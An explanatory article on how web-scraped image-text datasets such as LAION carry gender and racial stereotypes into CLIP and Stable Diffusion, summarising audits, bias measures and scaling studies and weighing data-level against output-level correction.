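# Stereotypes in Web-Scraped Image-Text Data: How AI Models Absorb Them and Whether to Correct Them in Training

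## How scraped images and captions teach a model what people look like

Image models generate pictures from written descriptions, label photographs, or find photographs that match a search. Many of them learn from image-text pairs, each made up of a picture and the text found with it on a web page. Developers gather hundreds of millions of these pairs, far too many for anyone to look through. The models learn what a bridge or a dog looks like, but they also learn patterns that nobody set out to teach, such as that nurses tend to be women and managers tend to be men. A generalised link like this between a social group and a trait, role or setting is a stereotype. Researchers have documented stereotypes in both the scraped data and the models that learn from it, but they disagree about how much of the problem comes from the data and whether developers should correct it in training or only afterwards,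 in the model's output.

### From a web page to a dataset

Suppose a construction firm's website shows a photograph of a man in a hard hat, with the *alt text* "engineer inspecting a bridge". Alt text is an optional short description, stored in the image tag in the page's code, that appears if the picture fails to load. Screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page.

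Common Crawl, which has archived the web since 2008, copies the page into one of its roughly monthly snapshots. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the non-profit LAION built its public datasets from these snapshots. LAION's software searched the archived code for image tags with alt text, detected the language and downloaded the pictures. It dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. An existing model, OpenAI's CLIP, then scored how well each picture matched its text, and LAION discarded every English pair that scored below 0.28, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. For the smaller dataset described in *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues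 (2021) had set the cut-off at 0.3 after inspecting examples by eye.

The finished dataset is a table of web addresses, texts, image sizes and match scores. It doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download them again. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists the LAION family as the most common open data for reproducing CLIP.

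Some filtering is hard to avoid, because web authors write alt text for other purposes and often write it badly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those that had it carried something useless like "blank". Many other descriptions are written for search engines. But when Hong and colleagues ran the filter on CommonPool, a scrape of 12.8 billion pairs, it removed material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured material relating to Western countries. Some groups that were already scarce in the raw scrape lost a larger share than common ones. The result probably applies to LAION too, because LAION's makers built their datasets in much the same way.

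CLIP learned to match images with captions from an earlier scrape of the web, so using it to filter a new scrape may reproduce the earlier one's stereotypes. If it scores "engineer" slightly lower for a photograph of a woman than for one of a man, some photographs of women engineers will fall just below the cut-off and be removed. Hong and colleagues hypothesize that this happens with stereotypes in general.

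### How CLIP learns

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs that OpenAI collected and never released. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of N pairs. OpenAI used N = 32,768.
2. An image encoder turns every picture into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same with every caption. The vectors have the same length, so any picture can go up against any caption.
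3. Compute the similarity of all N × N combinations. Only N of them are real pairs. The other N² − N, more than a billion at this batch size, are mismatches.
4. Adjust both encoders so that the real pairs lie closer together and the mismatches further apart.

In symbols, write s(i,k) for the similarity of picture i and caption k. The model's probability that caption k belongs to picture i is

p(i,k) = exp(s(i,k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/T),

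where T is a learned number that controls how sharply the model favours the best match. The penalty for picture i is −log p(i,i), which is small when the right caption gets nearly all the probability. The same calculation runs the other way, from captions to pictures, and training lowers the average of the two.

The supervision "relies solely on pairwise identity matching" (*Generative Models*, 2026), so no one marks which part of the photograph the word "engineer" refers to.

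Suppose 90 of every 100 pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men. Hard hats and blueprints help the model pick the right picture from the batch. A man's face also helps, because the batch includes thousands of pictures of brides, nurses and singers, and favouring men rules out many of them. Training strengthens any cue that lowers the penalty. After enough batches, the vector for "engineer" lies closer to pictures of men, and a man in a hard hat scores higher for the word than a woman in the same hat.

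OpenAI found associations of this kind in its own tests of CLIP. Radford and colleagues gave the model photographs of men and women in the US Congress, who all hold the same job. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to the men, and labels about hair more often to the women. When the researchers offered 300 occupations as labels and accepted any with at least 0.5% probability, the labels included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. At a 4% threshold, the top labels for both were sensible ones such as "lawmaker". The stereotypes were in the model, but whether users saw them could depend on the threshold. The choice of labels also matters. In a separate test on faces, CLIP put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 into crime-related or non-human categories, and the figure dropped to 4.3% once the researchers added the label "child".

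### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design that Stable Diffusion follows. During training, the system compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has a network guess the noise from the spoiled grid and the encoded caption. The penalty is the squared error of that guess,

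‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²,

where ε is the noise, z_t the grid after noise of strength t, and τ(y) the output of the text encoder for caption y. The caption enters through *cross-attention*, a mechanism by which each region of the picture draws on the words that bear on it.

*A-STAR* (2023) describes how a model generates a picture: it encodes the prompt, starts from pure noise, removes the noise over many steps, and decodes the result into an image. In the early steps, the blur could still become anyone. If the prompt contains the word "engineer", the guess with the smallest average error leans towards the faces that came with that word in training. Later steps turn that leaning into a particular face. A model that copied its data perfectly would draw a man for "engineer" about 90 times in 100.

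Two parts of Stable Diffusion learn to link words with how people look. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the text encoder is an already trained CLIP model that stayed fixed while the noise-removing network trained on English-language LAION data. The word "engineer" therefore carries whatever associations CLIP learned, and the noise-removing network adds those it learned from LAION. The developers warn in the card that "white and western cultures are often set as the default".

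### Two ways to be skewed

"Bias" can mean at least two things, which can vary independently, and *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) gives a formula for each. *Representation bias* is the largest gap between any group's actual share of the data and a chosen target share: max |πₖ − E[sₖ]|, where πₖ is the target for group k and E[sₖ] is its actual share. *Association bias* is the largest difference between how often a concept, such as an occupation, appears with members of a group and how often it appears with everyone else: max |E[y | s = 1] − E[y | s = 0]|, where y indicates the concept and s indicates membership in the group.

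Two invented datasets of 1,000 pictures, each showing one person, make the difference plain. The target is half men, half women.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Men (engineers among them) | 800 (80) | 500 (100) |
| Women (engineers among them) | 200 (20) | 500 (20) |
| Representation bias | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Association bias | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 |
| Men among engineers | 80% | 83% |

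The pictures of engineers alone look almost the same in both datasets. But adding pictures of women in the existing proportions would fix only dataset A. It would not help dataset B, where the fault is the link between men and engineering.

A model stereotypes when it turns a count in its data into a general rule about a group. Suppose a labelling model is given pictures of 100 men and 100 women in the same plain uniform, and it labels 70 of the women and 30 of the men "nurse". Nothing in the pictures except gender explains the difference, so the model is applying a rule about women. In nearly all this research, "gender" and "race" mean perceived gender and race, which an annotator or classifier labels from appearance and which may differ from the person's identity.

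### Skewed compared with what?

Any measure of representation bias depends on the target used for comparison, and disputes about image models are often about which target to use. For example, a model might learn from data in which 90% of the pictured engineers are men, in a country where men make up 80% of engineers. If it then draws 90 men in 100 pictures of engineers, its output matches the training data exactly but is 10 percentage points off the real workforce and 40 points off an even split.

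Choosing an even split as the target is a judgment about what ought to be, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open, since the right one varies with context. Workforce figures are factual, but they describe one country in one year, and a model's users live everywhere. Comparing a model with its training data helps trace the causes of bias. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model from simple counts in the data. The training data are also the baseline for *bias amplification*, where a model's output is more skewed than the comparable part of that data. Authors use "amplify" more loosely, so it is worth checking what they compared in each case.

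### The web before any model

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compares gender bias in online images with bias in text, public opinion and the workforce. It does not test image generators. The researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2020, they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each category, using fresh accounts so that browsing history could not affect the results. A total of 6,392 online workers labelled the faces, with three workers per face. Each category then got a score from −1 (all women) through 0 (even) to 1 (all men). For text, the researchers measured how close each category's word was to words for men or women in a language model built on Google News.

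Over the 2,986 categories with both measures, images averaged 0.14 and text 0.03. Men predominated in 62% of categories by the image measure and 56% by the text measure. For 685 occupations they could also compare with US labour statistics for 2019:

| Source | Average score | Equivalent share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Google News text | 0.00 | — |
| US workforce | 0.08 | 54% |
| Google Images | 0.15 | 57.5% |

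An even split is 0 on this scale, and the images are about twice as far from it as the workforce is. The averages count every occupation equally, however many people work in it. The comparison with the workforce is more reliable than the one with text, because the image and workforce figures are both simple shares of men, while the text score comes from distances between word vectors that the researchers had to rescale. They report that the results held with other ways of rescaling and for searches from five other cities, including Bangalore and Toronto. Search results are still a ranked selection, though, and a crawler also collects pages that Google would never show near the top. A later analysis of 1.4 million online images found that women appear younger than men across occupations and social roles, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*.

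Pictures also seem to change what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up occupations on Google, in either images or news text, and then rate which gender they associated with each occupation. The image group gave more strongly gendered ratings, by 0.06 on average. The text group's ratings did not differ from those of a control group that had searched for things like apples and guitars.

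The closest evidence for AI-generated pictures comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men, whereas men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States. Participants then saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman each of White, Asian and Black appearance, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.36% of the time before seeing any AI images, and 38.20% of the time after a series of exposures that each showed three generated headshots for 1.5 seconds. In a control group that looked at abstract fractal patterns, the rate went from 28.42% to 27.28%. The effect is moderate, the experiment had 100 participants, and how long the shift lasts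 is unknown.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests one reason why a model might exaggerate a bias in its training data. People judged whether arrays of faces looked more sad or more happy, and called 53% of them sad when the true figure was half. A neural network trained on their answers called 65% sad. When trained on random labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it answered "sad" every time, but when the labels were accurate apart from that bias, it reproduced the bias without amplifying it. If labels are unreliable, as alt text is, a model can match them most often by favoring the more common one. The parallel is loose, though, because a diffusion model draws samples, while this network had to pick one answer.

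### Three places to intervene

Developers can intervene at three stages to correct a stereotype such as the male engineer. *Data-level correction* changes the data before the model learns from it. Developers remove image-caption pairs, add new ones (such as captioned photographs of women engineers), or make some pairs count more in training. *Training-level correction* changes the training objective or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Output-level correction* leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt, the generation process or the finished result, as when a service adds "woman" to some requests for an engineer without telling the user.

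When parts of a system are trained separately, balancing one dataset may not change all of them. A perfectly balanced LAION would have changed what Stable Diffusion's noise-removing network learned but not its text encoder, which OpenAI had already trained on other data.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of examples or a new objective. It counts as training-level correction, even when the new examples are just a better-balanced set of pictures, because it changes the model's weights. Everyone who later uses or builds on that version starts from the changed weights.

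## LAION-400M: matching the data's gender skew to the models trained on it

If scraped pictures teach a model that engineers are men, then the words that come with the most male pictures in the data should also be the ones the model associates most strongly with men. Until recently this was hard to check because LAION's tables don't record who appears in the pictures, so researchers used substitutes. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) selected LAION-400M captions containing both a word of interest and a gendered pronoun, and found that the pictures tended to follow old gender stereotypes. But alt text often says too little to reveal anyone's gender. Other researchers compared models with US labour statistics, which describe the workforce rather than the training data.

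Girrbach and colleagues instead labelled the people in the pictures. They used every LAION-400M pair they could still download in September 2022, about 376 million, or 90.7% of the original dataset. They then compared their counts with results from 12 CLIP models and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

### A pipeline for 200 million people

Nobody could label that many pictures by hand, so the team chained several models together:

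1. An object detector called YOLO11 drew a rectangle, or *bounding box*, around each person it found, about 277 million in all. The team threw out every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed well with human ones. That left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
2. Three language models that accept pictures (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) each looked at a sample of 3 million boxes and chose between "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear".
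3. The team kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, 25,000 for each label. "Mixed" was so rare that about a quarter of that group rests on two models out of three.
4. A smaller and faster classifier, built on a relative of CLIP called SigLIP, learned from the agreed boxes and then labelled all 200 million.

For race, the team added a step. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, sampled a million boxes for each of seven groups, and kept a box only if the labels from all three models matched each other and the caption. For example, if a picture was found through the word "India", all three models had to label it South Asian. The team then trained the classifier on 25,000 boxes per group and another 25,000 that all three models had labeled unclear.

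Requiring models to agree protects against the quirks of any one model, but it also removes the difficult pictures. The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but this figure overstates its accuracy because those boxes came from the same agreed pool. On photographs labelled by people, which are a better test, the classifier matched the human label 95% of the time in one dataset and 90% in another. Girrbach and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the second dataset to mistakes in its labels.

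### People don't agree on race either

For race, the team had people check 648 pictures. The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which discounts the matches that two labellers would get by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.64 between the classifier and the humans, and about 0.65 between one human and another. If labellers used eight labels equally often, they would match by luck one time in eight, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean that they gave the same answer for about 69 pictures in 100. The classifier therefore does about as well as another person would, and a better one wouldn't help much, because the people it has to match often disagree with each other.

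An earlier project also found that labelers agreed more on gender than on race. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three online workers label each of about 35,000 people from Google Conceptual Captions, a web-scraped dataset of 3.3 million image-text pairs. Kappa was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for skin tone on a six-step scale. Merging the six steps into lighter and darker raised the kappa for skin tone to 0.59. The samples and labels differ from those in the LAION-400M check, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.65 may not mean much. Most of the workers lived in the United States, and a more varied group might have agreed even less.

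Carelessness doesn't explain all of this disagreement. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained classifiers on four face datasets that all sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, and then gave the classifiers the same faces to label. The results showed that each dataset applied the categories differently, and that some categories were much less stable than others. When an annotator had labelled a person White, the classifiers were most likely to agree if that person was blond.

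The race classifier for LAION-400M was trained on faces selected by agreement between three models. The models confirmed the caption for 33.5% of the Black candidates but only 2.7% of the Latino ones. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the small minority of candidates whose appearance led the three models to label them Latino. It classifies over 90% of such faces correctly in testing, but this is less impressive because the test faces were selected the same way. Its counts for the smaller groups are best treated as rough estimates.

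### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Men therefore make up about 55% of the boxes with a clear gender, which is 5 percentage points from an even split and a fairly small representation bias. But only 17% of the pictures with people show men and women together, so most captions about people accompany pictures of only one gender, and a model has many chances to learn which words go with which gender.

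White is the largest racial group, at about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times the share of the next largest, Black. The classifier labeled more than half of the boxes "unclear", so White people make up over half of those with a race label. Their true share may be higher, because in testing the classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than others. It may have the same problem with Black people, since boxes across the whole dataset that scored higher for "Black" also tended to score higher for "unclear".

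*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), listed at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, provides a comparison by auditing the larger LAION-5B. The researchers drew about a million web addresses from its English and multilingual parts, were able to download 464,161 pictures, and found 79,902 usable faces. They ran both FairFace and DeepFace, two standard classifiers, on these faces.

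| Dataset and labeller | What got a label | Men, where gender is clear | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' classifiers | 200 million whole people | about 55% | 28% of all boxes, over half of those with a race label |
| LAION-5B, FairFace | 79,902 faces | 57–61% | 50–60% |
| LAION-5B, DeepFace | the same faces | over 70% | 50–60% |
| Google Conceptual Captions, human workers | about 35,000 people | 64% | 62.5% |

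All four rows lean the same way, and the broad pattern (more men than women, a White majority among people with a race label) is fairly reliable, but the exact figures are not. Sampling error in the LAION-5B audit is about half a percentage point at most, yet its two classifiers differ by around ten points on the share of men among the same faces. Some of the gap between the two LAION audits must also come from method, because one counted whole people and allowed an "unclear" label, while the other counted faces and had no such option. Over half of the addresses in the later audit no longer worked, so it describes only the part of LAION-5B that was still online, which may differ somewhat from what the models of 2022 were trained on.

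The smaller audit found that women are overrepresented among younger people and underrepresented among older ones, which a simple count of men and women would miss. The crossover is at age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace. Adding women without regard to age would not fix this imbalance if most of them were young.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found that the data associated men with angry faces and women with happy ones. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest link possible), the link was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness. The software that classified the expressions is right only about two-thirds of the time on its own test set, and it may have learned to associate men's faces with anger from people who do the same. This is less of a concern with activity labels. In Conceptual Captions, workers labeling images for Garcia and colleagues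 described 42.8% of the women as posing and 5.1% as doing sport, compared with 21% and 26.9% of the men.

### Crime words, and how to read a relative change

OpenAI's own tests had shown CLIP putting crime-related labels on people's faces, so Girrbach and colleagues looked for such a link in LAION-400M. They took 63 words, from "thug" and "terrorist" to "phishing" and "tax-evasion", collected every picture with one of them in its caption, and dropped the pictures with mixed or unclear people. For each group they then worked out

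Δ = (share among crime-word pictures − share in the whole dataset) / share in the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

These percentages compare a group's share of the crime-word pictures with its share of the whole dataset, so a change of +206% does not mean that most crime-word pictures show Middle Eastern people. Suppose one group makes up 4% of the dataset and another makes up 60% (these shares are invented). If the first group's share changes by +206%, it makes up about 12% of the crime-word pictures. If the second group's share changes by −22%, it makes up about 47%, still nearly four times the first group's share.

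Bayes' rule turns the figure round:

1 + Δ = P(group | crime word) / P(group) = P(crime word | group) / P(crime word).

A picture of someone perceived as Middle Eastern is about three times as likely as the average picture to have a crime word in its caption, and about 3.9 times as likely as a picture of someone perceived as White (3.06 divided by 0.78). A picture of someone perceived as Black is about 1.9 times as likely to have one as a picture of someone perceived as White. These ratios don't measure how common crime words are. If one caption in 1,000 has a crime word overall, then about three in 1,000 do for the Middle Eastern group.

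A crime word in the caption also doesn't mean the pictured person is a criminal. The list includes "assault", "homicide" and "abduction", which bring in victims, and "prosecution" and "warrant", which bring in lawyers and police officers. "Battery" must also match some captions about phone batteries. The test is therefore a crude measure of whom the web portrays as criminal. It is a better measure of the data CLIP learns from, because CLIP's training doesn't distinguish suspects from police officers either.

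The race labels are a more serious worry. Random mistakes would shrink the differences between groups, in which case the real skew is larger than the table shows. But if the classifier treats a uniform or a desert background as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, war photographs could push that group's figure up. Both may be happening. War photographs do seem to contribute to it. When the team had a model describe every person in the dataset and looked for topics that stood out in each group, "firearms" and "military" came up for Middle Eastern men, while the topics for White people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers. Of the original captions that carried any sentiment, 40% were negative for the Middle Eastern group, compared with 33% for men in general and 21% for women.

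### Comparing the data with the models

The second half of the study tests whether skews in the data reappear in the models. It covers only gender and, for each word, uses one number for the data and one for each model.

The words came from a list of social categories that Guilbeault and colleagues had used to study Google Images and a list that Hamidieh and colleagues had drawn up to test models for bias. Girrbach and colleagues dropped words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 categories from the first list and 356 from the second.

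A word's score in the data is the share of pictures that show women, counting only pictures that have the word in the caption and show either only women or only men. If 90 of 900 such pictures for "plumber" show women, its score is 10%.

For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) over pictures of women − mean cos(y, c) over pictures of men] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all the pictures.

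Here c is the vector for the word, x, y and w are vectors for pictures, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 with the pictures of women and 0.21 with the pictures of men, and the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02, then d is (0.24 − 0.21) / 0.02 = 1.5. The word leans female if d is positive and male if d is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, because some words' similarities vary much more from picture to picture than others' do.

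The measure is more direct for Stable Diffusion. The team prompted versions 1.1 and 1.4 with a phrase for each category, such as "A picture of a nurse", aimed for 100 pictures per category that showed exactly one person of clear gender, and calculated the share of women.

They then plotted the models' scores against the data's and fitted a straight line. The fit is summed up by R², the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for:

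| Model | Pictures used to test it | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | people from LAION-400M | 0.71 |
| CLIP | two other image sets | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | its own output | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | its own output | 0.63 |

The headline figure of 60–70% comes from these results, with the lowest rounded up slightly. The pattern held across all 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for Hamidieh and colleagues' list, probably because that list includes adjectives such as "short" and "fit", which appear in many captions that aren't about people.

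### What 60–70% means

The obvious reading is that 60–70% of a model's gender bias comes from its data and the rest from somewhere else. That isn't what R² measures. It measures how well the data predict which categories lean more female than others, and by how much relative to the rest. It does not measure how strong the model's stereotypes are. Here are two invented models that would both score a perfect 1:

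| Category | Women in the data | Women drawn by model X | Women drawn by model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Student | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Nurse | 70% | 90% | 50% |

A high R² doesn't show whether a model exaggerates the skew in its data. Model X doubles every skew. Model Y's share of women is 20 percentage points below the data's in every category, which happens to make half of its nurses women. A straight line fits both models' results exactly, so R² is 1 for both.

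The prediction is also not very precise for any one word. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is 60% of the overall standard deviation (the square root of 1 − 0.64). If the share of women in a model's pictures had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across categories, the prediction would typically be off by 18 points.

The result is still strong. A simple count of the women and men who appear with a word, ignoring everything else in the captions and pictures, accounts for most of the differences between more than 2,000 categories. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct stereotypes in the data, and it suggests what to count. The mix of men and women in pictures captioned "engineer" should matter more for how a model depicts engineers than the mix in the whole dataset. The study didn't test that prediction. The team measured existing models and did not train any on altered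 data, so we can't tell from this work how much a model would change if a developer changed the mix.

### What the straight line can't settle

The CLIP models almost certainly got their associations from LAION-400M, since they were trained on it, but it is unclear which feature of the data is responsible. Words that appear with many pictures of women probably also appear with "her" and "ladies", and with pink backgrounds and certain clothes. Any of these could contribute to the associations, and their effect would be mistakenly attributed to the number of women pictured.

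Stable Diffusion learned from different data. Its text encoder was trained on OpenAI's private pairs, and the rest of the model on parts of LAION-5B. CompVis trained version 1.1 on English pairs and then on 170 million high-resolution pictures. For version 1.4, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page lists a further 225,000 training steps on a subset called "laion-aesthetics". Counts from LAION-400M still predict Stable Diffusion's output about as well as they predict CLIP's scores, probably because large web scrapes have similar skews. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix of people when they ran their classifiers on CC12M, another scrape with 12 million pairs. The audit is more useful as a result, since it probably applies to datasets that nobody outside a company can inspect, but a good fit can't show that a model learned its stereotypes from one particular dataset.

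A smaller problem is that InternVL3 helped produce the labels used to train the gender classifier and also labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. If it tends to mistake short-haired women for men, the error will appear in both sets of labels and make the dataset and the pictures look more alike than they are. The effect is probably slight, given how well automatic gender labels match human ones.

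Girrbach and colleagues suspect that much of the 30–40% that the line leaves unexplained also comes from the data, through indirect links. For example, "torque" might rarely appear with a person in the picture but often appear in captions alongside "mechanic", which comes mostly with men. A model could then learn to associate "torque" with men without seeing the word paired with a picture of a man. Counting direct co-occurrences would miss this, and the team left tracing such chains to later work.

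Some of the remainder seems to come from the models, though. The team thinks the true relationship for Stable Diffusion is S-shaped, so that moderate skews in the data become extreme ones in the output. Many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produce mostly men. But fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises R² by only one to three points, so the S-shape can't explain most of the remainder. Later training can also strengthen stereotypes that a model learned in its first round of training. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compares two versions of chat models that accept images, one from before they were trained to follow instructions and one from after. In their middle layers, both versions linked nurses and florists with women and firefighters with men. The "female" signal faded in the late layers of both, more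 sharply after the extra training.

The line also fits less well within narrow groups of words. Of the 59 crime words common enough to test, all but "felony" lean male in both LAION-400M and CLIP, but the size of the lean in the data poorly predicts its size in the model. The group is small, and because nearly all the words lean the same way, there is little variation for a line to explain.

For race, the comparison between data and models was inconclusive because most categories appear too rarely with people who aren't White. If 300 pictures of people have "plumber" in the caption and a group makes up 3% of the dataset, one would expect about nine pictures of that group, and the labels are uncertain enough that two or three of the nine could be wrong. The team therefore could not measure how much of the audit's largest skew, between Middle Eastern faces and crime words, carried over into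 the models.

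## LAION-400M and LAION-2B: whether more data brings more bias

If models pick up the skews in their data, it matters whether larger scrapes are less skewed than smaller ones, as many developers hoped. In 2021 Google trained a model called ALIGN on over a billion image-text pairs and skipped the expensive cleaning used for earlier datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes the belief behind this as "scale beats noise", meaning that wrong captions should average out against correct ones.

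Averaging over many examples corrects random errors, but not errors that all lean the same way. If one bridge picture in 50 has the caption "dog", the other 49 outweigh it. But if men make up 90% of the engineers pictured on the web, they will make up about 90% of those in a random sample of either 400 million or 2 billion pairs. A bigger scrape should therefore be about as skewed as a small one, unless the extra pages are different or the developers filter them differently. Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, is a way to check this, because both come from the same web archive and LAION-2B is more than five times as large.

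### What the 2021 audit found

Birhane and colleagues started with LAION's search page for LAION-400M, where in September 2021 harmless words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "small" brought up pornography. The page ran on CLIP, so the fault could have been in the search rather than the data, and the team went on to check the captions. Of 34,516 pairs with "Desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia) in the caption, 34.1% also had one of seven terms such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun".

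These counts are rough because "hot" is an ordinary word, and the search may also have matched it inside words such as "photo" and "hotel". But LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset was unsafe, and its own safety flag marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" pairs as unsafe. Probably the flag missed many unsafe pairs and the word list also caught many harmless ones.

The audit also gave an example of CLIP scoring a stereotyped caption above an accurate one. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP scored a caption calling her an astronaut at 0.28 and one calling her a smiling housewife at 0.31. LAION-400M's cut-off was 0.3, so the filter would have kept only the housewife caption.

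### The Hate Content Rate

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION’s Den*, compared the captions in the two datasets. They took 100,000 from each of 160 files, which gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. A program called pysentimiento scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The *Hate Content Rate* is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold P:

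HCR(P) = 100 × (captions scoring above P) / (all captions in the sample).

For the main comparison they set P at 0.5 and counted a caption if any of its three scores was higher than that.

| Dataset | Hate Content Rate | 95% confidence interval | Implied number of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% | about 1.2 million |
| LAION-2B | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% | about 8 million |

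The rate rose by about 15%. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious 12%, because they compare the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The samples are far too large for the increase to be chance, but it is small, from about 30 captions in 10,000 to about 34. Most of the extra millions come from the growth of the dataset rather than the higher rate.

LAION set a lower CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset, and the team suspects that the expansion also drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the archive. Because LAION-2B is both larger and more loosely filtered, we can't tell from the comparison whether size or filtering raised the rate.

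The measure also relies on one program to score hatefulness. The program gave a score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs, and not everyone would call that hate speech. More importantly, the measure misses stereotypes that involve no hateful text. A million captions reading "nurse at work" under pictures of women would teach a model a stereotype without raising the Hate Content Rate.

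### Identical models, 597 faces

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested how the larger dataset affects a model. They used OpenCLIP, an open project that reproduces CLIP and had released versions of three architectures trained on each of the two LAION datasets. The researchers showed these models photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Dataset, who had stated their own race and gender. All had neutral expressions and wore the same grey T-shirt. For each face, the model picked the best match from eight sentences that began "A photo of a" and ended in "human being", "criminal", "thief", "suspicious person" or one of four words for animals.

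The table shows how often "criminal" came first for men, with LAION-400M on the left of each arrow and LAION-2B on the right.

| Architecture | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (151 million parameters) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-B-16 (150 million) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

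With more data, the large model classified far more men as criminals, while the two small ones classified far fewer, so the effect of more data on this stereotype depends on the model. An earlier version of the test, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), concentrated on the large model and reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. That result alone would suggest that more data makes the stereotype worse.

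The gap between groups can grow even when the overall rate falls. In ViT-B-32, the extra data made the insult rarer for everyone, but its share fell much further for White men than for Black men, so the difference between them grew from 10 percentage points to 46.

In ViT-L-14, Black men's faces mostly moved from one insulting label to another. By the team's breakdown of the changes, "suspicious person" lost 65 points and "criminal" gained 63, while "human being" hardly changed. For White women's faces, "human being" lost 56 points, which went to "suspicious person" and "criminal".

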